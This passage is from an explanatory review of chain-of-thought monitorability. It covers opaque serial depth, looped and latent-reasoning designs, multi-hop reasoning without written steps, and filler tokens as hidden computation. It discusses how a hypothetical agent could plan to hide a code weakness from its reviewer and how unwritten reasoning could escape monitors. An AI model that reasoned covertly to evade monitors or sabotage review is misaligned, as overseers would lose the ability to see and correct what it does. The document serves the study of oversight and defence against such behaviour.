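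The estimated depth can depend far more on which points count as readable than on the arithmetic. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes the draft text and a set of internal vectors to the next. Engels and colleagues put DiffusionGemma's depth at 608,016 if the vectors count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. The ratio drops to 1.1 if the vectors count as readable.

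To find out which is fairer, Engels and colleagues cut each vector down to its eight most likely tokens, and the model did just as well on maths, science and programming tests. In a separate test, they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Performance again didn't drop, and most of those tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same place. This is decent evidence that this model's vectors are readable, though Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could change this. Sheffield and colleagues still class the model as deep, because nothing in pre-training ties the vectors to human language.

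### Designs that open longer paths

Looped transformers feed the output of a group of layers back into the same layers before writing each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an early version that looped 32 times per token scored 9.0%, while a model without loops scored 1.8% after the same training. Both could write out their reasoning, so the loops helped even when a chain of thought was available.

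There is less evidence that Huginn can use its loops in place of written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's internal states during arithmetic and found little sign of structured step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the written reasoning, extra loops didn't make up for the loss. Huginn is small by current standards, and the study didn't rule out reasoning that its tools couldn't detect.

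With continuous latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT, the path of unreadable computation can run through the whole answer, and each step adds a full forward pass to its depth. The same is true of a model that reasons in newly invented tokens with no human meaning. Those tokens carry no more bits than ordinary ones, but there is no reason to expect them to make sense to a monitor.

The full-bandwidth transformer is harder to recognise as a latent reasoner because it keeps writing ordinary text. At every step, it combines the token it has just written with its top-layer state and feeds both back to the bottom layer. A monitor can still read the CoT, but the top-layer state gives the model a second, much wider channel for carrying information between steps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one-billion-parameter versions matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much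 text, and their written reasoning was often shorter.

Wang and colleagues point out that their design adds no serial depth during writing beyond a constant factor, whereas Sheffield and colleagues treat it as a drastic increase. Both are right, because the design mainly changes how much of the depth is readable. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens also runs 1,000 passes in sequence, but a readable token links each pass to the next. In the full-bandwidth transformer, the chain of passes can bypass the tokens, so nearly all of the same depth becomes opaque.

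A recurrent model is not necessarily deep. Mamba models pass a hidden state from each token to the next, but this does not give them an unlimited opaque path, because the updates are simple enough for a parallel calculation to give the same result in far fewer steps. Since depth refers to the shallowest circuit, Sheffield and colleagues count these models as only moderately deeper than ordinary transformers.

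Memory can extend a path beyond a single answer. Notes that the billing agent saves as text add nothing to its opaque depth. But if it saves internal states on Monday and loads them on Tuesday, it can continue from where it stopped, and do the same on Wednesday. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers and the context length then no longer limit depth. Agents that pass internal states to one another create the same problem, and the longest chain of exchanges determines the depth.

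### Why a cap on loops may not cap depth

A developer can easily set a maximum number of loops per token for a looped model, but whether this limits the model's step-by-step reasoning between readable tokens depends on the KV cache.

Normally each loop has its own cache entries, so loop 3 on a new token reads what loop 3 stored for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move to later tokens or later loops, but never back to earlier loops. The length of the longest opaque path is the maximum number of loops, no matter how much the model writes.

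Separate entries take a lot of memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, which makes many designs impractical on small devices. Geiping and colleagues saved memory in Huginn by giving each token a fixed number of slots. Once the slots were full, later loops overwrote the results of earlier ones. With four slots, Huginn's score on a conversation test did not fall.

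Suppose a model runs eight loops per token and has four slots. Loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, and the next token's first loop reads loop 5's result from that slot. The model can build on this result through four more loops, then store the new result in the same slot for the following token's first loop to read. Each token therefore adds about four loops to the chain of reasoning, which is about 4,000 loops long after 1,000 tokens.

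If each loop is a full pass through the 60-layer model above, the cap of eight loops appears to limit depth to 41,280. With shared slots, the path over 1,000 tokens is about 20 million steps long. The model still has to write those tokens, but they don't have to contain any of the reasoning.

Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in this design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Two other shortcuts in the Huginn paper create similar paths. In one, the model processes a new token using the latest available entry for each earlier token, whichever loop produced it. In the other, the model starts each token from the final state of the previous one instead of a random state.

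The existence of a path doesn't show that a model uses it for long reasoning. Huginn wasn't trained with shared slots, and the conversation test shows only that sharing did no harm. A model trained with shared slots could learn to use the path. To prevent this, a developer can keep separate entries for each loop, or at least stop early loops from reading what later loops have stored.

A useful statement about depth therefore has to cover the whole output and include how the cache works. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" in depth, but he didn't specify how the cache works or whether the comparison covers the whole output.

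### How good a limit is depth?

The main advantage of a depth limit is that a developer can check it against the design, the training plan and the intended use before training begins. The model also can't lower its score by underperforming on a test. The gap between current and worrying designs is wide. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. A cap of 50,000 would allow all of those models but stop the 60-layer example after nine latent steps.

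It is much less clear that such a cap would be tight enough to prevent scheming. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* discusses a threshold from the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, who counts a model as relying on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations without producing readable words. By Roger's count, GPT-3 uses about 400 operations per pass, so the threshold allows 250 passes. The NLS formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000 per pass, so the same 250 passes would come to about 2 million. A limit with a lower number may therefore be no stricter, because the two methods count operations differently.

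Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher quoted in the post, says the circuit complexity experts he has asked agree that a depth bound must be "*very low*" to be worth much. He calls a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". The post takes him to mean layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred serial operations. His view fits the limits of the theorem by Li and colleagues, which guarantees that a fixed network eventually fails, but not that it fails at any task a schemer would need. Depth is more useful for detecting a drastic design change than for proving that a model can't plan in secret.

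Limiting depth also does not limit parallel work. A model could consider thousands of places to hide a weak check at once, as long as judging each one takes few steps. The problem is worse with groups of agents, because giving them parts of one another's caches might add little depth while letting them exchange a lot of information that no monitor can read. For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total computation in a system whose parts communicate without readable text.

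Depth also doesn't measure skill. Developers can train a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps, without changing its NLS depth. Depth can also rise without any gain in skill. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly rescaling small tables of numbers adds 12,200 steps to the count. This operation handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly be used for scheming. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

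NLS depth does not account for whether anyone can read the CoT, which is its most serious gap for monitoring. If reinforcement learning turns the CoT into gibberish, its tokens still count as readable because they began with ordinary meanings. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, since nobody can know before training how legible the CoT will be. They considered requiring legible text but lean against it, because developers might then train models to write clean English that doesn't reflect the models' reasoning. So a model could meet a strict depth limit and still reason at length in text that no monitor understands.

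Because of these gaps, most proposals combine depth with other evidence. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for regular, externally verified reports on the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would include internal prototypes, because a company can drop a bad design more easily early in development. The outside reviewers might not need to see the design, since they could interview employees and offer them a way to report false statements. Redwood Research also wants companies to test monitorability directly and to publish how they would trade it against performance.

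A binding cap is harder to agree on. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a coordination problem in which every developer might benefit from readable models but fear losing to a rival that builds cheaper, unreadable ones. It suggests voluntary, national or international measures, depending on how much readability costs. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning), one participant argues for commitments on both architecture and measured monitorability, because tests alone would make models look safer than they are.

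For looped models, a report or cap also has to cover settings the developer isn't using yet, because the developer could go from two loops to thirty without training a new model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the post on Astra, compares the number of loops to a dial that a company could keep low and later turn up. Sheffield and colleagues would give most weight to the greatest depth in actual use, but think the greatest depth at which a model still performs well could also be informative.

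## Can models chain facts without writing down the steps?

Opaque serial depth sets an upper limit on how many dependent steps a model could take unseen. To measure how many it actually takes, researchers ask questions that join two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" A person would first recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song, and then that his mother was called Lula. The second look-up depends on the first because the question doesn't name Stevie Wonder. Researchers call each look-up a hop. A model that has to answer immediately, with no chain of thought, must make both hops in its internal states.

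The two look-ups also have to happen in the right order. Transformers seem to store a fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the singer of "Superstition" is stored around layer 10 and Stevie Wonder's mother around layer 20. The model can find the singer first and then use his name to find his mother. If the facts are stored the other way round, the model finds the singer at layer 20, after the layer with his mother's name has already run. A CoT removes the problem, because the model can write "Stevie Wonder" and then read the name as input at layer 1.

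### Second look-ups that come too late

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) searched for both look-ups inside three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 questions of this kind. To test the first look-up, identifying the singer, they changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured whether the model's internal state moved towards the name Stevie Wonder. It did about 70% of the time. To test the second, finding the singer's mother, they pushed the internal state further towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did 60% of the time. Both effects appeared together in about 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

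Results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of types, the evidence for both hops appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second, and Yang and colleagues thought this might indicate a basic limit of the architecture or of pre-training.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, offered an explanation based on the order of the layers. They copied internal states out of a model as it read questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", inserted them into a different prompt, and had the model describe their contents. In a 40-layer Llama 2 model, John Lennon first became readable around layer 8, at the word "Imagine", and Yoko Ono around layer 17, at the end of the question. When a model knew both facts but got the combined question wrong, the intermediate answer (Lennon, in this example) usually became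 readable in a later layer than it did in questions the model got right.

If models fail because they finish the first step too late, a second run through the lower layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying the state from a later layer into an earlier one and resuming the run. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is a best case, because picking the layers requires knowing the answer. Still, it suggests that many failures happen because the model runs out of suitable layers, a shortage that looped transformers would relieve.

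A model can also make the second hop in its late layers and still give the wrong answer. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) gave Llama 2 7B prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model favoured the right person in 52.3% of 568 cases. In 42.4% it favoured the intermediate person, for example Mozart's mother, Maria, instead of her husband, Leopold. In these wrong cases, the upper layers raised the probability of the right person, but they raised the probability of the intermediate person more.

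### Right answers without any reasoning

A model can also get a two-hop question right without making two hops. It may have read a biography that mentions both "Superstition" and Lula, and learned to link them directly. Or it may guess a common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could easily produce the correct answer, the United States, from the actor's name alone. They therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

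Biran and colleagues used a simpler filter. For example, they shortened "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" to "the spouse of the performer" and "the spouse of Imagine", and discarded the question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono". This catches the crudest shortcuts, but a question could still pass if the model had memorised the answer to its full wording.

Invented facts avoid the problem, because no model can have read them before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 trios of linked names. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts, with 30 phrasings of each. For 450 of the trios, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine the facts. They then tested the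 models on the other 243.

The models learned the facts and could combine them well in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance without one. In the two open models, where the researchers could check the probability of the right city, it was hardly higher than that of a random city. The researchers then forced the facts into the right order by training the first kind of fact only into layers 0 to 12 and the second only into layers 12 to 24, but that didn't help either. Bad ordering alone should have spoiled only about half of the questions anyway.

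In other versions of the experiment, Llama 3 8B got some questions right when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained them along with ten irrelevant trios. The same-document result may not show that the model chained the facts, because Balesni and colleagues suspect that it may have learned to go directly from Russ to Showing.

The clearest success came when a model had to combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Because the person was fictional, no document could have supplied the answer directly. Across 17 sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions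 it had the knowledge to answer.

### Why the second fact is harder

An experiment from August 2026 suggests why a model can chain an invented fact to a real one but not to another invented one. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. It saw every fact on its own, but only some of them also appeared in two-hop training questions. The model eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in those training questions, even if it had seen the first fact only on its own. When it had seen the second fact only on its own, it never learned to answer, however long training continued.

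Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the layers divide the work. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are needed for the first fact, so the upper layers would have to look up the second, which they can't do.

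This explanation fits most of what Balesni and colleagues saw. In their failed test, Hay's birthplace had appeared in training only as a separate fact, whereas the creator of Scala may have come up in many combinations during pre-training. The explanation doesn't cover their attempt to force facts into the right layers, because that attempt did train upper layers to do the second look-up. They guess that the network may represent Hay one way as an answer and another way as the start of a new look-up, which seems more plausible in that case.

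Zhang and colleagues added a loop to their small model by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The same layers ran twice, so any fact available to the first look-up was also available to the second. The model then handled all the combinations. A developer who adds loops for efficiency might therefore remove one of the main obstacles to unwritten reasoning, even if the layers run only twice.

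### What each extra hop costs

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data a model needs to learn longer chains. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on 500 invented people and 20 relations, with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" With about 20,000 two-hop questions in training, the model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. Three-hop questions needed ten times as many examples, and four-hop questions needed a hundred times as many. Accuracy on four-hop questions was only 6.3% with fifty times the original amount of data, but reached 100% with a hundred times.

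The data requirement grew mainly because longer chains allow many more possible questions, not because of the extra hops themselves. With 20 relations to choose from at each hop, every person is the start of 400 two-hop questions but 160,000 four-hop ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four hops from the original amount of data. Training on two hops, then three, then four also greatly reduced the data needed, with the last stage requiring only five times the original amount. The hundredfold increase is a poor guide to what a developer's training would need, since ordinary training data includes easy questions as well as hard ones.

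The trained model worked through the people one after another, handling earlier links in lower layers and later links in higher ones. Yao and colleagues also proved that a model needs at least *k*/(8*pdH*) layers for *k* hops in the worst case, if its attention pattern doesn't depend on the person asked about. Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, *d* is the width and *H* is the number of attention heads. For their model with 16-bit numbers, this comes to one layer per 1.2 million hops, so the bound barely constrains real models, and the evidence that extra hops take extra layers comes from the experiment.

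Larger models trained on ordinary text may not work through the steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Biran and colleagues' method on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B showed the expected order, with the link readable around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first link at layer 5.6.

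Liu and colleagues think the early layers recall a broad set of related facts at once, including the likely answer, and later layers select from it. When they disrupted this early recall, the model became less likely to answer correctly. This may just be a more detailed description of shortcuts, because the questions were about real people and places whose names often occur together. Either way, a cap on serial depth can restrict step-by-step reasoning, but it would hardly restrict an answer the model reaches by association.

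### Frontier models against small ones

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested much stronger models on questions that link real facts through numbers. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A writer would have no other reason to mention Tesla and radon together. Greenblatt also chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge explains very few of the failures without written reasoning.

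When answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 17% and 5%. Adding meaningless filler tokens after the question raised Gemini's scores to 60% and 34%, and Opus 4's to 31% and 7%. The older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9% in its best setting. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The figures for Gemini are the least certain, because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for the model and marked as wrong any response that came back with reasoning, but this check could have missed hidden reasoning. He put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. The low scores on four-hop questions support his estimate, since a model that was writing out hidden steps should have done well on those too.

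*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of text. The test prompt contains all the facts needed to answer. It gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. The puzzle is seven sentences long, and guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

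Almost every model scored within five points of random guessing. Only the 8B transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. The same models could find a birth year stated directly in a short prompt at least 99.1% of the time, so the difficulty was in the second hop.

Differences in model size and amount of training probably explain much of the gap between these results. The best models Greenblatt tested were far stronger than an 8B model trained on a trillion tokens. The improvement since GPT-4 also makes it unlikely that the weak second-hop performance seen in 2024 was a fixed limit of transformers. Progress hasn't been uniform, though, as Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

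Facts in the prompt should be easier to combine than facts in the weights, because attention can match names directly and the order in which the layers store facts no longer matters. Greenblatt found this with Opus 4.5, which answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions when given tables of all the possible facts and the problem was repeated. But a model still has to learn how to do the matching. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B prompts that stated a species' genus and that genus's family. The model could usually name the species' family. Adding a second, unrelated species with its own genus and family halved the probability of the right answer, as if the model were picking one of the two families at random.

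Fine-tuning on only 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each fixed this, and the model then ignored as many as four such chains. Allen-Zhu tested models before any such training and argues that skills missing at that stage are hard to add later, but Guo and colleagues' result suggests that this skill can be easy to bring out in a 7B model. A developer therefore shouldn't treat failure on a two-hop test as a lasting limit, since a little training on similar problems could remove it.

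The choice of facts also changes the scores. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell slightly. Invented facts rule out shortcuts, but they may understate how well a model can chain facts, because the model has never used them for anything.

### Is two or three hops enough to scheme?

Most planning takes more than this. To hide a weakness from its reviewer, the billing agent would need several steps of reasoning, each dependent on the one before. None of the general-purpose models that Greenblatt tested could reliably chain even four facts from memory. Yao and colleagues' small model could, but only after training on a very large number of four-hop questions about the same people. An agent without such training would probably fail if it had to work out the whole plan in a single pass.

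A short decision, however, may need only two hops. The agent might know that changes to the login code go to a particular engineer, and that this engineer never reads the test files. It could then conclude that a weakness in the login tests would go unnoticed. Both facts could be in the agent's context, the condition in which Opus 4.5 did best. Balesni and colleagues make a similar point about their own tests, noting that the facts that matter for deception may be in the prompt, or much more prominent in the model's memory than trivia.

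In the comments on his post, Greenblatt was less sure about the prompt. He expects a model's best opportunities for sabotage to come when the relevant information is *not* in the prompt. But he expects that information to be much more closely connected than Tesla's age at death is to radon. If so, a model could work out a short scheme better than its results on trivia questions suggest. He also found that models are better at recalling several facts and adding them up than at chaining the same number of facts. Weighing a few considerations for and against acting may be more like adding than chaining.

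The tests may also overestimate this ability, because in all of them the model has nothing else to do. The billing agent would have to make its hidden hops while writing a sensible repair, and the two tasks might compete for the same layers.

Hidden hops can also replace only some of the steps in a CoT. Allen-Zhu notes that a model that takes two hops per written step could reason twice as deep in a CoT of the same length. Every second step could then be missing from the CoT that a monitor reads. For example, the agent might write that the login change needs new tests and that it will put them in a particular file, but not why it chose that file.

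A depth cap could not realistically prevent two-hop reasoning without written steps. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to do it perfectly, so a cap low enough to prevent it would rule out every useful language model. A cap could still stop a developer from adding loops that make longer chains easier. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that long unwritten chains take a lot of training to learn unless a model gets practice on shorter ones, so a developer could also avoid rewarding models for answering multi-step questions without a CoT. Allen-Zhu instead recommends putting simple two-hop examples into pre-training early on. That could well make models more capable, but it would also give them practice at reasoning that a monitor can't read.

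## Do meaningless tokens give a model room to reason?

In Greenblatt's tests with multi-hop questions, models did better when he put filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it couldn't have contained a hint. The improvement must have come from computation inside the network while it processed the filler.

### How a dot can help

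A model processes a dot through every layer, like any other token. If the dot comes after a question, the model can combine parts of the question at that position and store the result in the KV cache to use when it answers. As a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out, dots placed before the question can't help in this way, because the model can't attend to later tokens when it processes them.

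*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a puzzle that suits dots well. In a simplified version, the model gets a list of numbers and has to say whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten. The list 3, 5, 4, 2 contains six pairs, so the model can use six dots to check one pair each. At one dot, it adds 3 and 5 to get 8, then, in the next layer, looks for a 2 in the list and finds it. It checks the other pairs at the other dots at the same time, and at the final token it only has to combine the results to see whether any check succeeded. A list of twelve numbers would need 66 dots but no extra layers.

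A dot can't carry the sum back to layer 1 as a written "8" can, so filler barely changes the depth measures described earlier. Doubling the length of the text with filler raises the 60-layer model's NLS depth from 5,160 to 5,220.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that filler can still extend what a network can compute. In its construction, each filler token represents one gate or wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers compute one layer of gates. If the network's numbers have a fixed precision, enough filler lets it solve every problem in AC⁰, the class of shallow circuits from Li and colleagues' theorem, rather than only some of them. If the precision grows slowly with the length of the input, filler lets the network solve problems in TC⁰, a larger class that also allows gates that count how many of their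 inputs are on. TC⁰ includes parity, which two-layer transformers in a small experiment learned with filler but apparently couldn't learn without it.

Filler alone probably doesn't let a model carry out long chains of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, found the same TC⁰ limit for a slightly idealised transformer, then showed that loops can raise it. Loops add depth to the width that filler provides, so a network with both can work out whether any route connects two points on a map of links, which filler alone probably can't do. A developer who adds loops to a model may therefore also make filler more useful to it.

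### From no benefit to a large one

Early experiments found that meaningless tokens didn't help. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of ellipses. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on some. The forum post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit either.

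Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. Their four-layer model solved the three-number puzzle 66% of the time without dots, close to guessing, and 100% of the time with them. But it needed very specific training data, in which half the examples contained dots and half contained the written-out sum of every pair. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, it did no better than a model without dots. Training it on written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use dots either. Most human reasoning is of that kind, so the researchers thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

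Adding meaningless tokens during pre-training can also help. London and Kanade describe an experiment in which Goyal and colleagues pre-trained a model with up to 50 special "pause" tokens and improved its scores on language and maths tests.

In 2025 Greenblatt found that several frontier models benefited from filler without any such training. Two papers from July 2026 examined how common this is and what the models do with the extra tokens.

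### Thirteen frontier models

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested models on three tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions, and counting the variables in a piece of code. They told the models to answer immediately. Where the interface allowed it, they also wrote the filler and the word "Answer:" into the model's reply, so the model had no chance to reason in words.

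Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. The comparison of all 13 models used a count from 1 to 100 as filler, which takes about 200 tokens. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no clear gain on either.

Opus 4.6 appeared to do much better still, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but the higher figure is probably inflated. Its interface didn't let the researchers start the reply for it, so they asked it to count, and about 90% of the time it wrote out its reasoning. They discarded those answers, and the remaining problems were probably easier.

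Baherwani and colleagues tested a few models with 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, lists of animals and the word "pause". Nearly every kind helped Opus 4.5, but the effects on Qwen3-235B were much more erratic. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most with no worked examples in the prompt helped it most with ten. The newer Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler but 0% after a list of animals, because it dropped the short answer format and wrote at great length.

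### A hidden condition

Baherwani and colleagues added a rule to the multiplication task to test whether filler could serve a second goal. The system prompt told the model to reply "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product met a certain condition. The model had to check the condition without writing anything down. The table shows how often it correctly replied "N/A" to problems that met the condition.

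| Condition on the product | Opus 4.5, no filler | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is odd | 33.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 8.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Four times it leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With filler, Opus 4.5 got better at spotting odd products, and it multiplied as accurately on the other problems as it had without the rule. Its gains on the two harder conditions were too small to be significant. Qwen3-235B also followed the rule far more often with filler, but when the condition was an odd product, its accuracy on the other problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%.

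The result for Opus 4.5 is evidence that filler can help with a second goal without hurting the first, but the second goal was very simple. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model just needed to check the last digit of each. Since it could usually multiply the numbers correctly, its errors probably came from not recalling the rule before it answered. The effect also rests on few problems. About a quarter of random products are odd, so in a set of 1,000 problems, an 11-point gain on the odd ones is fewer than 30 extra correct replies.

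Without filler, Qwen3-235B never replied "N/A", even when the product was odd. The jump from there to 98.8% seems more likely to have come from the model starting to follow an instruction than from it gaining room for arithmetic.

Whoever wrote the system prompt also knew the rule, and anyone could see the "N/A", so only the check was invisible. Baherwani and colleagues say the experiment demonstrates a capability and don't claim that filler would let a misbehaving model evade a monitor. For the billing agent, a comparable check might be whether the engineer who never reads test files is on duty today. Filler might help the agent with a check of that size, but nothing here suggests that it could work out a whole plan this way.

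### Failed attempts to train the ability

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning on multiplication raised its accuracy without filler from 42.0% to 66.5%, but adding filler to the trained model changed its score on 10,000 problems by less than half a point, which could easily be chance. They then trained Qwen to imitate filler that Opus 4.5 had produced. This also failed, as one might expect, because the useful work happens inside Opus 4.5 and a count from 1 to 100 contains none of it.

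Other experiments rewarded Qwen for moving its work on a second maths question into its written reasoning about the first, but it found easier ways to get the reward. For example, when the reward depended on keeping the second question's share of the text small, Qwen simply wrote more about the first.

Such training is possible despite these failures, since pre-training with pause tokens worked. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) goes further and trains a model to reason in a short series of abstract tokens with no meaning in human language. Developers also have a commercial reason to try, because processing supplied filler in parallel is cheaper than having the model write out its reasoning token by token.

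### What the dots contain

Outside researchers can't look inside Claude to see what it does with filler, so *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was a small system of equations with made-up variable names. For example, if bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? The model has to work out that cad is 79 before it can reach the answer, 129.

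Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's accuracy on a slightly easier version from 18.4% to 36.4%. Gains on other tasks were often smaller. When the task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 24.1%, and Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%.

The researchers usually supplied the filler, but filler also helped when a model wrote its own. Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in words, produced filler as instructed in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

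To test whether the models used what they had stored at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, such as 79 in one and 64 in the other. They copied the KV cache entries for the 100 dots from the first problem into the second and changed nothing else. The first problem's answer rose from 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the dots' entries clearly held information specific to the problem. However, the model gave that answer outright in only 6.4% of cases, and more often the copied entries disrupted its answer to the second problem.

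In a version with two elements, 12 of the 53 filler positions seemed to contain the first atomic number. Transplanting those 12 produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had very little effect.

Brauer and colleagues could also read many of these values directly. Their main tool, the logit lens, treats a state from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens it would produce. They applied it to every filler position, subtracted whatever was common to all problems, and combined the results into a list of 50 tokens. A judge model that hadn't seen the question then guessed the values from this list. With the better of two judges, the right values were among the top two guesses in 82–94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Without a judge, they were among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases. All these figures cover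 only problems that the model had answered correctly. When the researchers gave the judge a list from a different problem, its score fell to about 1%.

The judge relied heavily on context. When DeepSeek V3 added atomic numbers, the judge found both numbers 82.3% of the time from the full list, which often included element names, but only 36.4% of the time from the numbers alone. The equations offered no such context, and the judge barely improved on the 82.1% that the researchers got there by reading the top two numbers.

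The layout of the values fits the theory that filler adds width. With filler, the values in the equations appeared in the same order through the layers as without it, but were spread over many positions. In a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

### Hidden work, or just a nudge?

A sceptic could say that the model doesn't use filler to reason. Filler might instead shift the model's attention to more useful parts of the prompt, or make it answer more carefully. One commenter on the early negative results suggested that strange filler might make the input seem so odd that the model "looks harder at it".

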